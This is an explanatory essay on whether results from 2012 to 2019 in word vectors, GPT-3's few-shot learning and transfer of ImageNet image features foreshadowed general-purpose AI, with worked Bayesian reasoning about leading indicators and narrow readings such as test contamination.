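# Early signs of general ability in AI, 2012 to 2019, and what to watch now

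## What counts as an early sign of generality

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For most of the field's history, each program did one thing. A program that read handwritten digits, for example, could not sort photographs. Generality is the ability of one trained system to do many different tasks, including tasks nobody trained it for. Systems that were general enough to be useful appeared around 2020. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers published several results that now seem to point toward generality. Whether a careful reader could have seen this at the time depends on what makes a result a sign of generality and on what else might have produced it.

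### Machine learning around 2012

In 2010, a researcher who wanted a computer to recognize objects in photographs began by collecting photographs and finding people to label them. She then wrote code to measure whatever she thought would matter in a picture, such as the directions of edges, and fed the measurements to a statistical method, often a support vector machine, that learned to tell the labels apart. The method would work on almost any data, but the labels and measurements were useful for only one task. For speech or translation, different specialists started again with new data and measurements.

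Labelling the data for a single task could take years. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures for the task of naming the object in a picture. It grew to 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that their first plan, having undergraduates choose and label the pictures, would take more than 18 years. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did it in two.

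A neural network is a large set of simple units, each of which computes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and passes on a result. To read a handwritten digit, the network takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces ten probabilities, one for each digit. Training starts from random weights, and after each example an algorithm strengthens the connections that push toward the right answer and weakens the others. Banks were processing checks this way by the mid-1990s, but the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on. Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses 85 percent of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous winner.

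AlexNet revived the field, but it was weak evidence of generality. The ImageNet contest supplied 1.4 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, and the test used the same categories. The network learned which patterns to respond to instead of relying on hand-designed measurements, but it still needed the labels and did only one task.

### How one network can serve many tasks

The network replaced those measurements with a *representation*, which made reuse possible. A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input and that other programs can use. For example, a phone's photo app might turn every picture into a few hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same dog get similar lists. The search box and the feature that sorts pictures into albums can then both use these lists.

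A *language model* is a system trained to predict the next word, word piece or character of a text. A phone keyboard that suggests "birthday" after "happy" uses a small one. Nobody has to label the training text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in it.

Suppose an email company wants to catch spam. It can start with a language model already trained on millions of web pages, without any particular use in mind. This first stage is called *pretraining*. The company can then train the model further on five thousand emails that its staff have marked as spam or not spam, which is called *fine-tuning*. If the resulting filter catches more spam than one trained on those emails alone, *transfer* has occurred, meaning that training on one task has improved performance on another. The company can also skip its labelled emails, show the pretrained model a message and ask in plain words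 whether it is spam. Doing a task without any training or fine-tuning on examples of it is called *zero-shot*.

Each step in the email story relies less on data made for the task, which is a step toward generality. Progress in this direction was slow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) noted that strong performance still typically required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The paper considered this a serious limitation, partly because a large labelled dataset is difficult to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. It added that a big network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns in it, so that its test score exaggerates its real ability, and that people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples.

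### The outcome the signs had to predict

The first standard for judging the earlier signs is GPT-3, the model that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented in May 2020. It had nearly the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion adjustable weights, or parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. The team trained it on 300 billion word pieces, mostly from web pages but also from books and Wikipedia. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see what size alone contributed.

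*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) used GPT-3 in a new way, testing it on tasks without fine-tuning, so its weights stayed fixed throughout. For translation, the prompt (the text that the model has to continue) contained English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and ended with one more English sentence for the model to translate. The paper called this *few-shot* when the prompt held several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and *one-shot* when it held one. In the *zero-shot* tests, the prompt held an instruction but no worked examples. For multiple-choice questions, the paper compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers.

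The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
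| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | none given |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none given |

Other systems beat GPT-3 on most of these tasks, and by a wide margin on the reading exams. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That narrowly beat the 69.0 of BERT-Large, an earlier network fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The case for generality rests on the range of tasks that one fixed set of weights could do, including puzzles the researchers had made up so that the training text would be unlikely to contain them.

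Some of GPT-3's results were easier to forecast than others. The error in predicting text fell along a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Earlier work had described that curve in smaller models, and GPT-3 stayed close to it. Accuracy at arithmetic did not follow such a curve, so people could not use the expected prediction error to forecast when a model would be able to add. The full model added two-digit numbers without a mistake and got 80 percent of three-digit additions right. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and harder problems less than a tenth of the time.

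Researchers showed little interest in the paper at first, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3's significance. Generality is easier to see by late 2026, when general-purpose models work as agents, using software tools to carry out jobs over many steps. One of the tests in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* sets them multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and the leading model, Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5 percent. Mercor built that test itself, and there are harder ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covered eleven domains from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These scores can't be compared with one another, because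 each depends on how hard its makers chose to make the test. They do show that people now try the same few models on banking, biology and chip design, and that the models make some progress on the tasks.

It is less clear how much of that breadth extends to tasks the models weren't trained for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits much of the gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes. A model trained this way in many fields can have broad abilities without being good at unfamiliar tasks.

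### Leading indicators and narrow readings

A *leading indicator* of generality is a result that is more probable if generality is coming than if it is not. "Coming" needs a date, or no result could ever count against it, so take the claim to be that something like GPT-3 will exist by 2020. The definition then has an exact form, from the standard rule of probability for updating on evidence:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if generality is coming ÷ probability of the result if it is not)

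A forecaster might start by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that generality is coming, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a paper whose result she thinks had a 60 percent chance of appearing if generality is coming and a 20 percent chance if it is not. Because the result is three times as likely if generality is coming, her odds should rise to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. She would be right to call the paper a leading indicator, even though she still thinks generality is probably not coming.

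The formula does not include how impressive a result is. AlexNet's 10-point margin astonished people, but we would have seen the same margin if neural networks had become superb at labelled image recognition and nothing else. A weak score on a task the system was never trained to do can shift the odds more.

A *narrow reading* is an explanation of a promising result that does not involve generality. It lowers the ratio by raising the denominator, the probability of seeing the result without generality. Suppose our forecaster realizes that the test questions may have been in the training data. A model could then easily get such a score without generality, so she raises that probability from 20 percent to 50. The ratio drops to 1.2 and she ends at about 12 percent, almost where she began. If somebody later checks the data and finds no overlap, her estimate regains most of what it lost. A dull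 control experiment can therefore be more useful to a forecaster than the headline score.

Brown and colleagues ran such a check on GPT-3. Its training text came from the web, as do many test questions. They tried to remove the overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore made a clean version of each test, usually by dropping every item that shared a run of thirteen words with the training text, and scored the model again. This flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed. One exception was the Winograd test, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles. The team found 132 of them in the training data, and the score fell by 2.6 percent on the clean part. Several other tests were almost entirely contained in the training text, and the team reported no results for them. For three-digit addition,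 they searched the training text for 2,000 test problems and found only 17. Memorized sums cannot account for an 80 percent score, and some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like calculation than recall. The clean items might by chance have been easier, which would hide some memorization, but the team thought this unlikely because so many tests showed almost no change.

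Besides overlap, another possible narrow reading is that the examples in the prompt taught GPT-3 nothing and only helped it identify a task it had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues left this open and suspected that the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned translation from its training text. Removing stray symbols from a word looks more like a skill it learned from the prompt, since its accuracy rose from 8 percent with no examples to 67 percent with many. Even if this reading held for every task, it would weaken the case for generality less than overlap would, because a network that had learned dozens of tasks from ordinary text, without anyone labelling data for them, would already be a long way from the machine learning of 2012.

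### Judging a result by its date

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. After a football match, most people remember having thought that the winners looked stronger. In the history of a technology, the bias makes papers that led to later advances stand out, while equally promising papers that didn't are forgotten. This makes it harder to estimate how often such results appear when nothing follows, because the forgotten papers are the evidence.

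It also makes doubters look foolish even when their conclusions were fair given the evidence they had. At the end of 2011, the public evidence on ImageNet was two contests, both won by support vector machines, with hardly any improvement from the first to the second. Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet, according to her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes. Just before GPT-3, another group of researchers saw that doubling the size of the largest models gained only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, the last-word test. They concluded that adding more hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which is far friendlier to the idea, says its author had also thought that returns to size were starting to diminish. GPT-3 then improved the LAMBADA record by 18 percentage points.

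Hindsight can also make an early result seem less important than it was. In May 2020, the right comparison for a score of 80 percent on three-digit addition was with other systems that had learned only to continue text. The score is poor for a computer, and it looks trivial next to what the agents of 2026 can do.

The remedy is to judge each result by what was public on its date: the paper as it first appeared, the rival explanations its readers could have thought of, and the failures they already knew about. Later recollections and web pages that their authors keep editing need care. *The Scaling Hypothesis* is about a model announced in May 2020, but the page now links to its author's follow-up of May 2022 and to later work, so a confident sentence in it may date from the week of the announcement or from years afterwards.

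## Word vectors that served many language tasks, 2011 to 2014

A year before AlexNet, language researchers had evidence that unlabelled text could improve several different programs at once. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) worked on four standard tasks in which a program labels the words of a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word as a plural noun, a past-tense verb and so on. Chunking finds the noun phrases and verb phrases. Named-entity recognition identifies people, places and organizations, and semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom.

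Each task had its own hand-designed measurements, and the harder tasks had more of them. The leading program for semantic roles needed several complete grammatical analyses of every sentence from other programs. Collobert and colleagues used almost the same neural network for all four tasks. It began with a table of 50 numbers for each of 100,000 words. A list of numbers that stands for one word is called a *word vector*, or word embedding. To tag a word, the network looked up the vectors for that word and the two words on each side, passed them through a layer of 300 units and gave each possible tag a score. For semantic roles, it used the whole sentence, because a verb can be far from the words that go with it.

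These networks did worse than the specialists' systems when trained only on labelled text. The table of word vectors had five million numbers to learn, but the labelled collections had between 200,000 and a million words, which meant that many words appeared only a few times. In one table trained this way, the closest words to "France" included "persuade" and "collation".

The team therefore first trained the table on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and the news agency Reuters. The network read eleven words at a time, along with a copy in which a random word replaced the middle one, and learned to give the real text a higher score than the copy. After four weeks of training on Wikipedia, the closest words to "France" were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". The team then copied the vectors into the four networks and trained the networks on the labelled text as before.

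| Task | Labelled text only | With vectors from unlabelled text | Established specialist system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.24 |
| Chunking | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.29 |
| Named-entity recognition | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.31 |
| Semantic role labelling | 70.99 | 74.15 | 77.92 |

The scores for part-of-speech tagging are percentages of words tagged correctly. The others are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed labels and false ones. Adding unlabelled text closed most of the gap to the specialist systems on three tasks and just under half on semantic roles.

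Most of the gain on the named-entity test did not depend on training the vectors on text similar to the test. The test used Reuters articles, as did about a quarter of the unlabelled text, but vectors trained on Wikipedia alone had already raised the score to 87.58.

Collobert and colleagues also trained the tasks jointly, with shared vectors and a shared layer, to see whether labels for one task would help another. The gains were marginal at best, and named-entity recognition got slightly worse. The comparison was uneven, because the labelled collections were tiny beside the unlabelled text. Still, the results showed in 2011 that nearly all the useful transfer came from ordinary text, which was plentiful, rather than from labels for other tasks. The team thought even larger collections of text would help, but training already took weeks.

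### How word2vec learns its vectors

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google (2013) set out to reduce the computation needed to train word vectors. Most of the computation in earlier networks took place in a hidden layer between the word vectors and the prediction. The team removed that layer, and the simpler model could be trained on far more text in the same time. Their software, word2vec, offers two ways to train the vectors.

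In the phrase "the old king wore a crown", the *continuous bag-of-words* method, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the words around "king" and uses the average to predict "king". The order of those words makes no difference to the average. The *skip-gram* method uses the vector for "king" to predict the words nearby, up to ten places away in the main experiments. Both methods slightly adjust the vectors involved after each prediction. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "king" and "emperor", end up with similar vectors because those vectors are trained to predict similar words. After training, the user keeps one vector for each word and discards the rest of the model.

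Skip-gram took three days on one processor to learn word vectors of 300 numbers each from 783 million words. An earlier language model had needed eight weeks to learn from 320 million words.

### Arithmetic with words

The vectors became famous for a kind of arithmetic that Mikolov and other co-authors had first noticed in the vectors of that slower model. Suppose that each word has only two numbers, the first roughly for royalty and the second for femaleness. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) Let "man" be [2, 1], "woman" [2, 3], "king" [9, 1] and "queen" [9, 4]. Then

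king − man + woman = [9, 1] − [2, 1] + [2, 3] = [9, 3]

No word sits exactly at [9, 3], so the program finds the nearest one, "queen". This answers the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", although nobody trained the program to solve analogies. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace the idea to psychology, where Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that the four words of an analogy form a parallelogram.

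Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 such semantic questions (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 syntactic ones (great is to greater as tough is to what?). They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500. Only the exact word counted as correct, so guessing from a vocabulary of thousands would score almost nothing.

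They then trained CBOW with vectors of four sizes on six amounts of news text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions that used only the 30,000 most frequent words.

| Words of training text | 50 numbers per vector | 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 600 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 13.4 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| 49 million | 15.7 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 98 million | 18.6 | 27.8 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
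| 196 million | 19.1 | 28.7 | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| 391 million | 22.5 | 33.4 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| 783 million | 23.2 | 32.2 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Training on 32 times as much text added about 10 points with 50 numbers per vector and 26 points with 600. Larger vectors also helped little without more text. At 24 million words, going from 300 numbers to 600 added less than a point. Mikolov and colleagues concluded that vector size and training data have to grow together, and noted that the popular practice was to use plenty of data but vectors that were too small.

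This is one of the more useful tables a forecaster could have found in 2013. For the largest vectors, the last doubling of the text still raised the score by almost 4 points. Mikolov and colleagues predicted that more data and larger vectors would do significantly better, though they didn't fit a formula to the results, as others later did for the power-law error curves of language models. Their skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers, trained on 6 billion words, scored 65.6 percent on the full test. The next year another team reached 75 percent with 42 billion words. It is unclear whether a high score on this test meant very much.

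### What the analogy test measured

The search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule and found that the arithmetic almost never worked. In 93 percent of cases the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in our example), and in another 5 percent it was the word in the place of "woman".

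This can happen with the invented vectors if "woman" is moved from [2, 3] to [2, 1.5], close to "man". The sum is then [9, 1.5], which is close to "king" and far from "queen". The step from man to woman is now 0.5 and the step from king to queen is 3, so the two pairs don't share a common difference. The program still returns "queen" because "king" is excluded and "queen" is the nearest word left.

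To measure how much this effect contributed to the score, Linzen skipped the arithmetic and chose the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This got 70 percent of plurals right. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still got 45 percent. Plurals were the extreme case. Across all categories, the best set of vectors scored 60 percent with the arithmetic and about 24 with the nearest neighbour, so much of the arithmetic's success must have another source. But that success was uneven, and accuracy fell from 69 percent to 17 when Linzen reversed the questions about American cities. One reason is that many cities share a state, so the differences between cities and states can't all be the same.

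The choice of questions also made the vectors look more capable than they were. By Linzen's counts, about 85 percent of the semantic questions ask which country or state a city belongs to. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that vectors that had scored 75 percent on the original test scored below 30 percent on BATS, a larger and more varied set. Chen and colleagues compared the vectors with thousands of human judgements of whether two pairs of words had similar relations. The differences between vectors matched those judgements well for pairs like soldier and gun, but the standard similarity measure failed completely for opposites like old and young.

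### The link to older word counts

It was also unclear how much the neural network had contributed. Long before word2vec, linguists had described a word by counting the words found near it. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) built count vectors from Wikipedia, with a separate number for each possible neighbouring word and position, and used the same arithmetic to solve analogies. The count vectors gave the right answer for 45 percent of the analogies, compared with 63 percent for word2vec.

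Levy and Goldberg then noticed that, if all the vectors have the same length, the arithmetic amounts to finding a word that is similar to "king", similar to "woman" and unlike "man". When these similarity scores are added, a large one can outweigh the others. For the word that is to Baghdad as England is to London, the program returned Mosul, because its similarity to Baghdad outweighed the fact that it isn't a country. Multiplying and dividing the scores instead gave the right answer, Iraq. With that change, the plain counts reached 68.2 percent and word2vec 66.7 percent. They concluded that the network was preserving patterns already present in the counts rather than discovering new ones.

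Their other paper of that year, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, explained why. In the version of skip-gram that most people used, the program takes each real pair of neighbouring words and makes *k* false pairs by drawing the neighbour at random. It also learns a second vector for every word in its role as a neighbour. To compare a word with a neighbour, it multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results. Call this sum *x*. Training pushes *x* up for real pairs and down for false ones:

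upward push = observed count × 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ)

downward push = *k* × count expected by chance × eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

The two pushes balance when

x = log(observed count ÷ count expected by chance) − log *k*

Suppose "throne" would appear next to "king" once by chance in some collection of text, but actually appears there 100 times. With *k* = 5, the balance is at log 100 − log 5, or about 3. The first term, log 100, is the pair's *pointwise mutual information*, a standard measure in older research. The balance is exact only if the vectors are long enough. In practice, vectors of a few hundred numbers each have to compress a table with billions of cells, and the training favours accuracy on frequent pairs.

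This also helps explain the arithmetic. Subtracting the logarithms for "man" from those for "king" shows how much more likely each neighbour is beside "king" than beside "man". If the same ratios hold between "queen" and "woman", the four word vectors form a parallelogram. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) made this kind of reasoning into a proof, with explicit terms for the errors when real words fit the pattern only loosely.

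*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) built its vectors directly from such ratios. In its text, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about a twelfth as likely, and "water" was about equally likely near either. The method fits vectors to the logarithms of how often words appear near each other, giving less weight to rare pairs. This was the method that reached 75 percent with 42 billion words.

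If plain counting can solve the analogies, then the analogies were poor evidence that neural networks in particular were on the way to generality. Still, unlabelled text evidently contained a good deal of information about grammar and geography, and simple methods could extract it with little computation.

### What the vectors were good for

Stronger evidence came from adding the vectors to working systems. Pennington and colleagues took a program for named-entity recognition that already used 437,905 hand-designed features, and added a vector of 50 numbers for each word and its neighbours. They trained it on one collection of Reuters articles and tested it on that collection and two others. The F1 score rose from 85.4 to 88.3 on the Reuters test, from 77.4 to 82.9 on the second collection, and from 73.4 to 82.2 on the third. The gains were larger on the two collections that the program had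 not trained on, where a system that had learned only patterns specific to one dataset should struggle.

CBOW vectors and the vectors from Collobert and Weston's earlier work did nearly as well. One set of vectors made purely from counts helped about as much, although simpler count-based ones barely helped. So the benefit didn't depend on one team's method. Together with the results on the four tasks of 2011, this was good evidence that representations learned from unlabelled text transfer to other tasks.

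The gains from word vectors were still only modest evidence that something like GPT-3 would exist by 2020, because better word vectors would improve taggers whether or not such a system was coming. A forecaster might have put the chance of these gains at 90 percent if it was coming and 60 percent if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise her estimate of the chance of such a system by 2020 from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

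She would have had good reasons not to go further. Each word had a single vector, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Context-dependent vectors became popular only in 2018, with ELMo. The vectors also did very little by themselves. Mikolov and colleagues tried skip-gram on a test that asks which of five words best fills a gap in a sentence, and it got 48 percent right, slightly less than an older method based on counts. Combined with recurrent language models, it set a record of 58.9 percent. Anyone with a new task still had to collect labels and build a system that used the vectors as one of its inputs. For the email company's spam filter, this was transfer, but the company still couldn't ask a model in plain words whether a message was spam.

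### Directions in current models

The idea behind the arithmetic, that a concept can correspond to a direction in a network's numbers, has lasted better than the analogy test. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions inside language models for gender, the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, and strengthening that direction made the model write about the bridge.

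Some models represent other concepts as shapes, arranging the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A relation may also lack a simple direction if its examples are rare in the training text. Researchers found a direction for countries and their capitals but none for companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a concept has a direction makes sense only for a particular concept, in a particular layer of a particular model, tested on particular data. Even then, finding a direction doesn't prove that the model uses it.

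The original arithmetic works less well in a modern network because its internal numbers store much more than meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that king − man + woman was only somewhat effective on the raw internal numbers of Llama-2-7b, an open language model. It worked better when the researchers separated the part that carries meaning from other information, such as spelling.

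Newer models provide similar evidence. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) discusses research that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pushing the model along these directions changed its behaviour, so their link to behaviour is causal. But the paper points out that the directions might track the kind of situation the model is in, which emotion words describe only roughly, and that a probe built from 171 emotions would miss any part of the situation those words don't capture.

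## Image features that transferred from ImageNet, 2012 to 2019

At the workshop that followed the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers argued about what AlexNet's win meant. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) reduced the argument to how far the result would carry over to Pascal VOC, another contest, in which a program also has to find where each object is. This was the right question to ask about generality, because the answer would help show whether a network trained to name the objects in photographs could be useful for other image tasks, as word vectors were starting to be for text tasks. The first answers appeared about a year after the workshop.

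### How to reuse a trained network

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe an eight-layer network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each of the first five layers slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches them. The first layer's filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and after training they mostly respond to edges and blobs of colour. The next two layers have 4,096 units each and combine information from the whole picture. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category in the ImageNet contest. Training the 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two graphics cards. The team wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

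The last layer is useful only for the contest's categories. The 4,096 numbers just before it must contain the information used to tell those categories apart, and some of that information might be useful elsewhere. Suppose a botanist has 20 photographs of each of 100 kinds of flower. She runs every photograph through the trained network without changing its weights and keeps only the 4,096 numbers. She then trains a linear classifier, which scores each kind of flower by a weighted sum of those numbers. This means learning about 4,000 weights for each kind, compared with 60 million for the whole network, so a small collection of photographs may be enough.

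In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tried this method with their own copy of AlexNet. On Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, they got 86.9 percent right with 30 training pictures per category. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed measurements, had scored 84.3. With a single training picture per category, they still got 33 percent right. On a test of 397 kinds of place, such as abbeys and diners, the score rose from 38.0 to 40.9. On bird species it rose from 56.8 to 58.8, and to 65.0 when they ran the network on each part of the bird separately.

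Those margins are small, and they look smaller beside a control that Donahue and colleagues ran. With random weights in place of the trained ones, the network's features did about as well as traditional hand-designed features. Some of the network's usefulness therefore came from its structure rather than from training on ImageNet.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence that the features transfer. They trained a classifier on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of office object. The classifier got 52 percent right using the network's features, compared with 11 percent using a standard set of hand-designed features. Features that captured only the look of one collection of photographs should have failed this test.

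### Tasks further and further from ImageNet

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, extended the test to tasks that were less and less like the original one. They used OverFeat, a publicly available network similar to AlexNet, without adjusting its weights. They began with naming objects in Pascal photographs, which is nearly the task OverFeat was trained on. They then moved on to recognizing kinds of room, species of birds and flowers, and attributes of people, such as whether someone is wearing a hat.

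| Task | Best earlier system | Reused features | Reused features with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in Pascal photographs | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

The scores for scenes, birds and flowers are percentages correct. The other two are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones. The "best earlier system" excludes systems that reused a network trained on ImageNet, such as the one with which Donahue and colleagues had already reached 65.0 on the birds. For the last column, Razavian and colleagues made 16 versions of each picture by cropping, rotating and mirroring it (data augmentation), and also rescaled the network's numbers.

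Without augmentation, the reused features lost to the specialists on scenes, birds and flowers by between 3.5 and 6 points, so the gains in the last column came partly from augmentation and not only from the network. But the specialists had advantages that the reused features lacked. The best earlier bird system learned from pictures on which people had marked the beak, wings and other parts, and the best flower system first separated the flower from its background. An older system that used general-purpose measurements and no marked parts had scored 17.3 on the birds, while the plain reused features scored 53.3. This 36-point gap is more informative to a forecaster than any of the records, because neither method was designed for birds.

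Razavian and colleagues also tested retrieval, where a program is given one photograph of, for example, a building and must find others of the same building. This needs no labelled examples, because the program can look for pictures with similar lists of numbers. Retrieval was the closest these experiments came to a zero-shot test. The augmented features, combined with a search over different parts of each picture, scored slightly higher than the best comparable systems on Paris buildings (79.5 against 78.2) and holiday photographs (84.3 against 82.2), slightly lower on sculptures (42.3 against 45.4), and much lower on Oxford buildings (68.0 against 81.7). The competing systems had learned from pictures similar to those in the tests. The comparison left out systems that also check whether the geometry of two pictures agrees, which the team did not expect to beat.

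### Finding objects as well as naming them

Girshick and colleagues answered the workshop's question most directly, using object detection, in which a program has to name each object and draw a box around it. Their system used an existing method to propose about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretched or squeezed each region into a square, ran it through a copy of AlexNet, and fed the resulting 4,096 numbers to a set of linear classifiers, one for each of Pascal's 20 categories.

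Progress on Pascal detection had been slow between 2010 and 2012, and a leading older system scored 33.7 on the 2007 version of the test. With the network's weights fixed, the new system scored 46.2. Fine-tuning the network on Pascal's own labelled boxes raised this to 54.2, and a further step that corrected the position of each box brought it to 58.5. (These are the scores in a later revision of the paper. A reader of the first version, in November 2013, saw lower ones, because the team had not yet added the box correction or found the best settings for fine-tuning.)

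The team then replaced AlexNet with a newer 16-layer network that had done well in the 2014 ImageNet contest. They changed almost nothing else, and the detection score rose from 58.5 to 66.0. Detection could now improve when someone built a better network for a different task.

Overlap between test pictures and ImageNet can't explain a gain of 20 points. Some of Pascal's test pictures were also in ImageNet, since both collections drew on the photo site Flickr, but Girshick and colleagues found few of them. Matching the photographs' identification numbers turned up 31 of the 4,952 test pictures, and a search for near-duplicates raised the count to 38, which is less than 1 percent. For the 2012 test it was 1.5 percent. Overlap between categories is harder to dismiss. Razavian and colleagues pointed out that ImageNet covers more or less everything in Pascal, so the network had already been trained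 on other pictures of dogs, buses and sofas.

### Which layers are general

These experiments showed that something in the network transferred. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how much, layer by layer. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each.

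To test the first three layers of network A, for example, the researchers copied and froze them, added five new layers with random weights on top, and trained only the new layers on task B. If this network was as accurate as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers were general enough for task B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the first three layers of network B. Those layers had already learned the right task, so any drop in accuracy had to come from separating them from the layers above.

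The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third lost a little, and the later ones lost more. The control showed a second cause of the loss besides specialization to the original categories. Even layers copied from network B did worse when the cut came in the middle, because neighbouring layers had learned to work together in ways that the new layers could not relearn. This explained most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialization explained most of it at layers six and seven.

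Random halves of ImageNet are very similar, because each gets about half of the cats and half of the dogs. The team therefore also divided the dataset into man-made and natural things. When they copied and froze all seven layers below the last, accuracy dropped by 8 percent between the random halves and by 25 percent between man-made and natural things. The 4,096 numbers in the reuse recipe come from layers six and seven, the layers most affected by this difference between categories.

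Yosinski and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the copied layers instead of freezing them. These networks were on average 1.6 percent more accurate than networks trained on B alone. Longer training did not explain the gain, because a control trained for just as long on B did not show it. Surprisingly, transfer helped even though B had 645,000 labelled pictures. But the two tasks were very similar, and later work on less similar tasks did not find the same benefit.

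### When reuse stopped helping

By 2018, image researchers routinely started from a network already trained on ImageNet. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets to see whether those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better elsewhere. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

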